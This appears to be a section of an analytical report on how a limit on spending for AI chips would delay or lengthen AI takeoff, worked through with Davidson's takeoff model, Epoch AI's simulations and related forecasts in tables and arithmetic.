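Growth in spending on hardware research takes longer to have an effect, because progress depends on all the research done so far. *Takeoff speeds report* puts the lag at more than ten years. Suppose research spending has always grown by 5% a year, and its growth rate rises to 17% at wake-up. With the returns to research that Davidson assumes, operations per dollar would be only about 50% higher after five years than if growth had stayed at 5%, but almost six times as high after ten. A short takeoff would be over before most of this gain arrived.

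### The start and the end of takeoff

A ceiling can delay the start of takeoff, its end, or both. The table compares a low ceiling with one ten times as high, using Cotra's growth rates and Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude between start and end.

| When takeoff starts | Delay of the start | Delay of the end | Takeoff with the higher ceiling | Takeoff with the lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
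| 3 orders of magnitude before spending reaches the lower ceiling | none | 1.2 years | 11.0 years | 12.1 years |
| Just as spending reaches the lower ceiling | none | 3.9 years | 11.7 years | 15.6 years |
| 2 orders of magnitude after | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 14.0 years | 15.6 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude after | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 15.6 years | 15.6 years |

In the last row, spending reaches even the higher ceiling before takeoff begins, so the lower ceiling delays the start and end of takeoff by the same amount and its length doesn't change. If spending instead reaches the lower ceiling during takeoff, the ceiling delays only the end, and takeoff lasts longer. These takeoffs are much longer than Davidson's because the calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research.

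*Takeoff speeds report* notes that if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a faster takeoff means full automation arrives later, because earlier systems have done less to speed up the work. A lower ceiling also delays full automation, but it doesn't shorten takeoff. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the length of takeoff alone whether a change has brought full automation closer.

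### Using up the room to grow

Training runs can also grow by using a bigger fraction of the world's chips. Davidson estimates that this fraction grew at about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018, or tenfold every 18 months. He expects engineering problems to slow further concentration. His guesses range from a factor of ten every four years to a factor of a hundred in one year.

Davidson's growth rates without AI's help are 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers are still concentrating chips and 0.4 afterward. At these rates, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years if developers can't concentrate chips any further, seven and a half if the fraction they concentrate can still grow tenfold, and under six if it can grow a hundredfold.

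Concentrating chips early therefore makes takeoff slower, which Davidson calls counterintuitive. Suppose developers make the last tenfold increase in the largest run's fraction of chips before takeoff instead of during it. AI reaches the 20% mark two and a half years sooner, and takeoff takes two and a half years longer. Full automation arrives at the same time, because the largest run reaches its maximum fraction of chips by then in either case. In practice, full automation would probably come somewhat sooner, because AI would start helping with research earlier.

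Davidson doesn't conclude that developers should scale up faster, because bigger training runs might alert investors to AI's potential and bring wake-up forward by many years, leaving less time for safety work and other preparation.

There is also an argument that early spending makes takeoff faster. Reaching 20% automation takes a fixed amount of effective compute, so if more of it comes from spending, less has to come from better algorithms and hardware. AIs doing research would then have more easy improvements left to find and more chips to run on. This argument applies if takeoff starts while spending is below its limits. If spending would have reached those limits before takeoff anyway, spending more in earlier years barely changes the starting conditions.

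Growth in world chip production complicates the argument, because the longer developers wait, the more chips someone could later gather for one run. Spending quickly leaves less time for those chips to accumulate. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether takeoff is a few years or a few decades away.

### When AI speeds up research

The delay formula divides by the growth rate of effective compute, so a lower ceiling causes less delay when research is faster. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, cutting the ceiling to a tenth delays the predicted date by 2.3 years. At 200% the delay is 1.2 years, and at 400% it is seven months.

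Davidson's results suggest how much AI could raise that growth rate. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research or economic growth, and about five years if it does. Crossing four orders of magnitude takes average growth of 77% a year over 12 years, or 184% a year over five. Lowering the ceiling to a tenth of its level would delay the predicted date by three years at the first rate and 15 months at the second.

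However, later acceleration doesn't always reduce the delay caused by a lower ceiling. Suppose spending reaches both ceilings while effective compute is growing at 59%, and AI starts to speed up research once effective compute passes some threshold. If effective compute passes that threshold 3.9 years later with the lower ceiling, the acceleration and full automation also come 3.9 years later, however fast progress is after the threshold. The delay would shrink only if research sped up on the same date in both forecasts, for example because new research methods came from elsewhere.

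Assumptions about how much AI speeds up research can move the predicted dates as much as a large change in the ceiling. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts that coding will be fully automated about three to five years later than the same group's earlier model did. A significant part of the difference comes from a smaller assumed research speedup before that point.

### What Davidson's simulations show

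Epoch AI ran Davidson's model 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from his probability distributions. *Monte Carlo analysis* gives an 89% chance of full automation before 2100. The results below are rounded to the nearest year, except for the length of takeoff.

| Percentile | Wake-up | 20% automation | Full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 | 1.2 years |
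| 50th | 2037 | 2038 | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| 80th | 2055 | 2059 | 2070 | 7.6 years |

The simulations are ranked separately in each column, so a row doesn't describe a single scenario. That is why the median dates for 20% automation and full automation are five years apart even though the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years.

A rough reconstruction shows why the 10% ceiling seldom affects these dates. Under Davidson's assumptions, spending on graphics processors is about 0.1% of world output in 2030. If it grew at 20% a year until the median wake-up date, and then at 22% until the median date for full automation, it would reach only about 1% of output, so even a 3% ceiling wouldn't limit it. If wake-up and full automation instead happen at their 80th-percentile dates, the same growth rates bring spending to 10% of output around 2057, thirteen years before full automation. A lower ceiling would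 therefore delay Davidson's latest dates much more than his median dates.

Actual spending has risen much faster than in this reconstruction. It is now 0.6% of output and would reach 10% around 2041 at Davidson's central growth rate, slightly before his median date for full automation. But if the extra money buys more compute, full automation also comes sooner. So updating the starting share without rerunning the model could make the ceiling look more important than it is.

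With the same compute requirements, Cotra's framework gives 2053 as the date for full automation, and Davidson's median date is ten years earlier. Davidson attributes the difference to a higher limit on spending, AI's help with research, and the option of running AI for longer instead of training it more. His limit on spending for one training run is about four times Cotra's. At 59% growth, a fourfold difference accounts for at most 2.3 years, so most of the ten years must come from the other two changes.

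Epoch AI also published a parameter importance analysis for Davidson's model, which it describes as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". The stored copy of the results website lacks the table, so it doesn't show how much the ceiling or the growth rates matter in the full model.

Another of Epoch AI's simulations can be used to estimate indirectly how much a lower ceiling would delay full automation. It reduces the median compute requirement for full automation from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31, which brings the median date forward by almost ten years, to late 2033, or about two years for each order of magnitude. Once a ceiling binds, lowering it tenfold has roughly the same effect on the largest training run as raising the requirement tenfold, so it should delay full automation by something like two years. This estimate could be too low, because a lower ceiling also leaves fewer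 chips for running AI and for research, or too high, because two years is an average over the whole period and research is faster near the end.

Other uncertain inputs have larger effects. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for results. Assuming a stronger penalty for this can delay full automation in Davidson's best-guess scenario from 2040 to 2045, a longer delay than the one estimated for a tenfold lower ceiling.

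Changing one input at a time can understate the effect of spending limits, because the inputs tend to change together. If AI earned little, investors would probably set a lower ceiling, raise spending more slowly and wake up later, and research would get less money. For example, someone who lowers the ceiling because they expect AI to have trouble with work outside software has the same reason to choose a later date for wake-up. The two delays partly add up.

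### If compute grows more slowly

Some recent models simulate slower compute growth directly, without specifying a ceiling. The effect on the predicted dates depends on whether algorithms keep improving at their old pace.

If training compute grows at 161% a year, Epoch AI's figure for language models since 2020, and algorithmic efficiency grows at 110%, their combined growth rate is 271%. If compute growth then halves while algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the total falls to about 190%, and a milestone three years away takes 4.3 years. But in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress is proportional to compute growth, so the wait doubles to six years.

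This difference, which is larger than most of the delays from changing the ceiling, comes from what the models assume about research. In the first calculation, researchers find better algorithms at the same rate however many chips they have. A strictly proportional model rules out progress when compute stops growing, which seems too pessimistic, since people could still improve algorithms on the chips they had. Over a few years of moderately slower growth, the correct answer is probably between the two.

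In the AI Futures Model, slower compute growth can both delay takeoff and lengthen it, where takeoff is the period from an automated coder to superintelligence. With settings that put the automated coder in January 2040, superintelligence follows in March 2044, a little over four years later. The interval is almost the same when a different setting causes the late start. With settings that bring the coder sooner, the interval can be as short as 2.7 years.

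The likely reason is that compute grows more slowly in the later years of the model's path, so a later takeoff has less new compute to draw on. A higher compute requirement for the coder also makes automation rise more gradually, which may contribute. In either case, a slowdown tied to calendar dates can lengthen a takeoff that already starts late. The simple calculation behind the table of takeoff lengths leaves out this effect, because its growth rates stay constant once spending reaches its ceiling.

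### If software alone can sustain takeoff

Suppose AI can do all software research and the number of chips stays the same. Better algorithms let those chips run more AI researchers, who find better algorithms faster. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Davidson assumes that each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before. If research effort doubles along with efficiency, the next doubling takes only 1.74 ÷ 2, or 87%, as long. Progress then keeps accelerating without any new chips until algorithms approach their limits.

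Research also requires experiments, which use chips. If experiments have weight *a* in research and researchers have weight 1 − *a*, then with a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a factor of only 2^(1 − *a*).

| Weight of experiments | Growth in research effort per doubling of efficiency | Time for the next doubling (previous doubling = 1) | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
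|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 0.87 | 6 months |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.23 | 2.5 years |

In the first case, efficiency improves a thousandfold in six months. Even if spending on chips grew at 22% a year, it would rise by only about 12% in that time, so it hardly matters whether the ceiling is 3% or 30% of world output. The number of chips developers already own matters more, because a tenth as many chips would run only a tenth as many AI researchers. A ceiling could therefore slow a software-driven takeoff if it had limited purchases for years beforehand.

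If experiments have a weight of 50%, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress depends increasingly on new chips. The ceiling then affects the rate of algorithmic progress as well as the size of training runs. The delay formula above would understate the delay, because it assumes that algorithms improve equally fast under a high ceiling and a low one. Experiments may be even harder to replace than this calculation implies. If researchers and experiments are complements, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up research only by a limited factor.

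The evidence behind Davidson's 1.25 is weak. He cites estimates of research effort based on the number of people publishing papers. From 2012 to 2020, effort grew 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked data). Over the same years, the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition fell 52% a year. Dividing 52% by each of the three growth rates gives between 1.2 and 2.6 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. Any value in that range would be enough for acceleration if experiments didn't matter.

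But researchers also had far more compute. The same report cites a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. If much of the improvement came from larger experiments, these estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than they imply. The two influences are hard to separate in past data because researchers and compute increased together.

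Davidson expects superintelligence to follow full automation in less than a year, mainly because AI would multiply software research more than tenfold while algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. A ceiling on chip spending has little effect on that forecast if researchers are the main limit on software progress. But if experiments are the main limit, developers would have to wait for more chips, and a low ceiling could lengthen the time to superintelligence from months to years.
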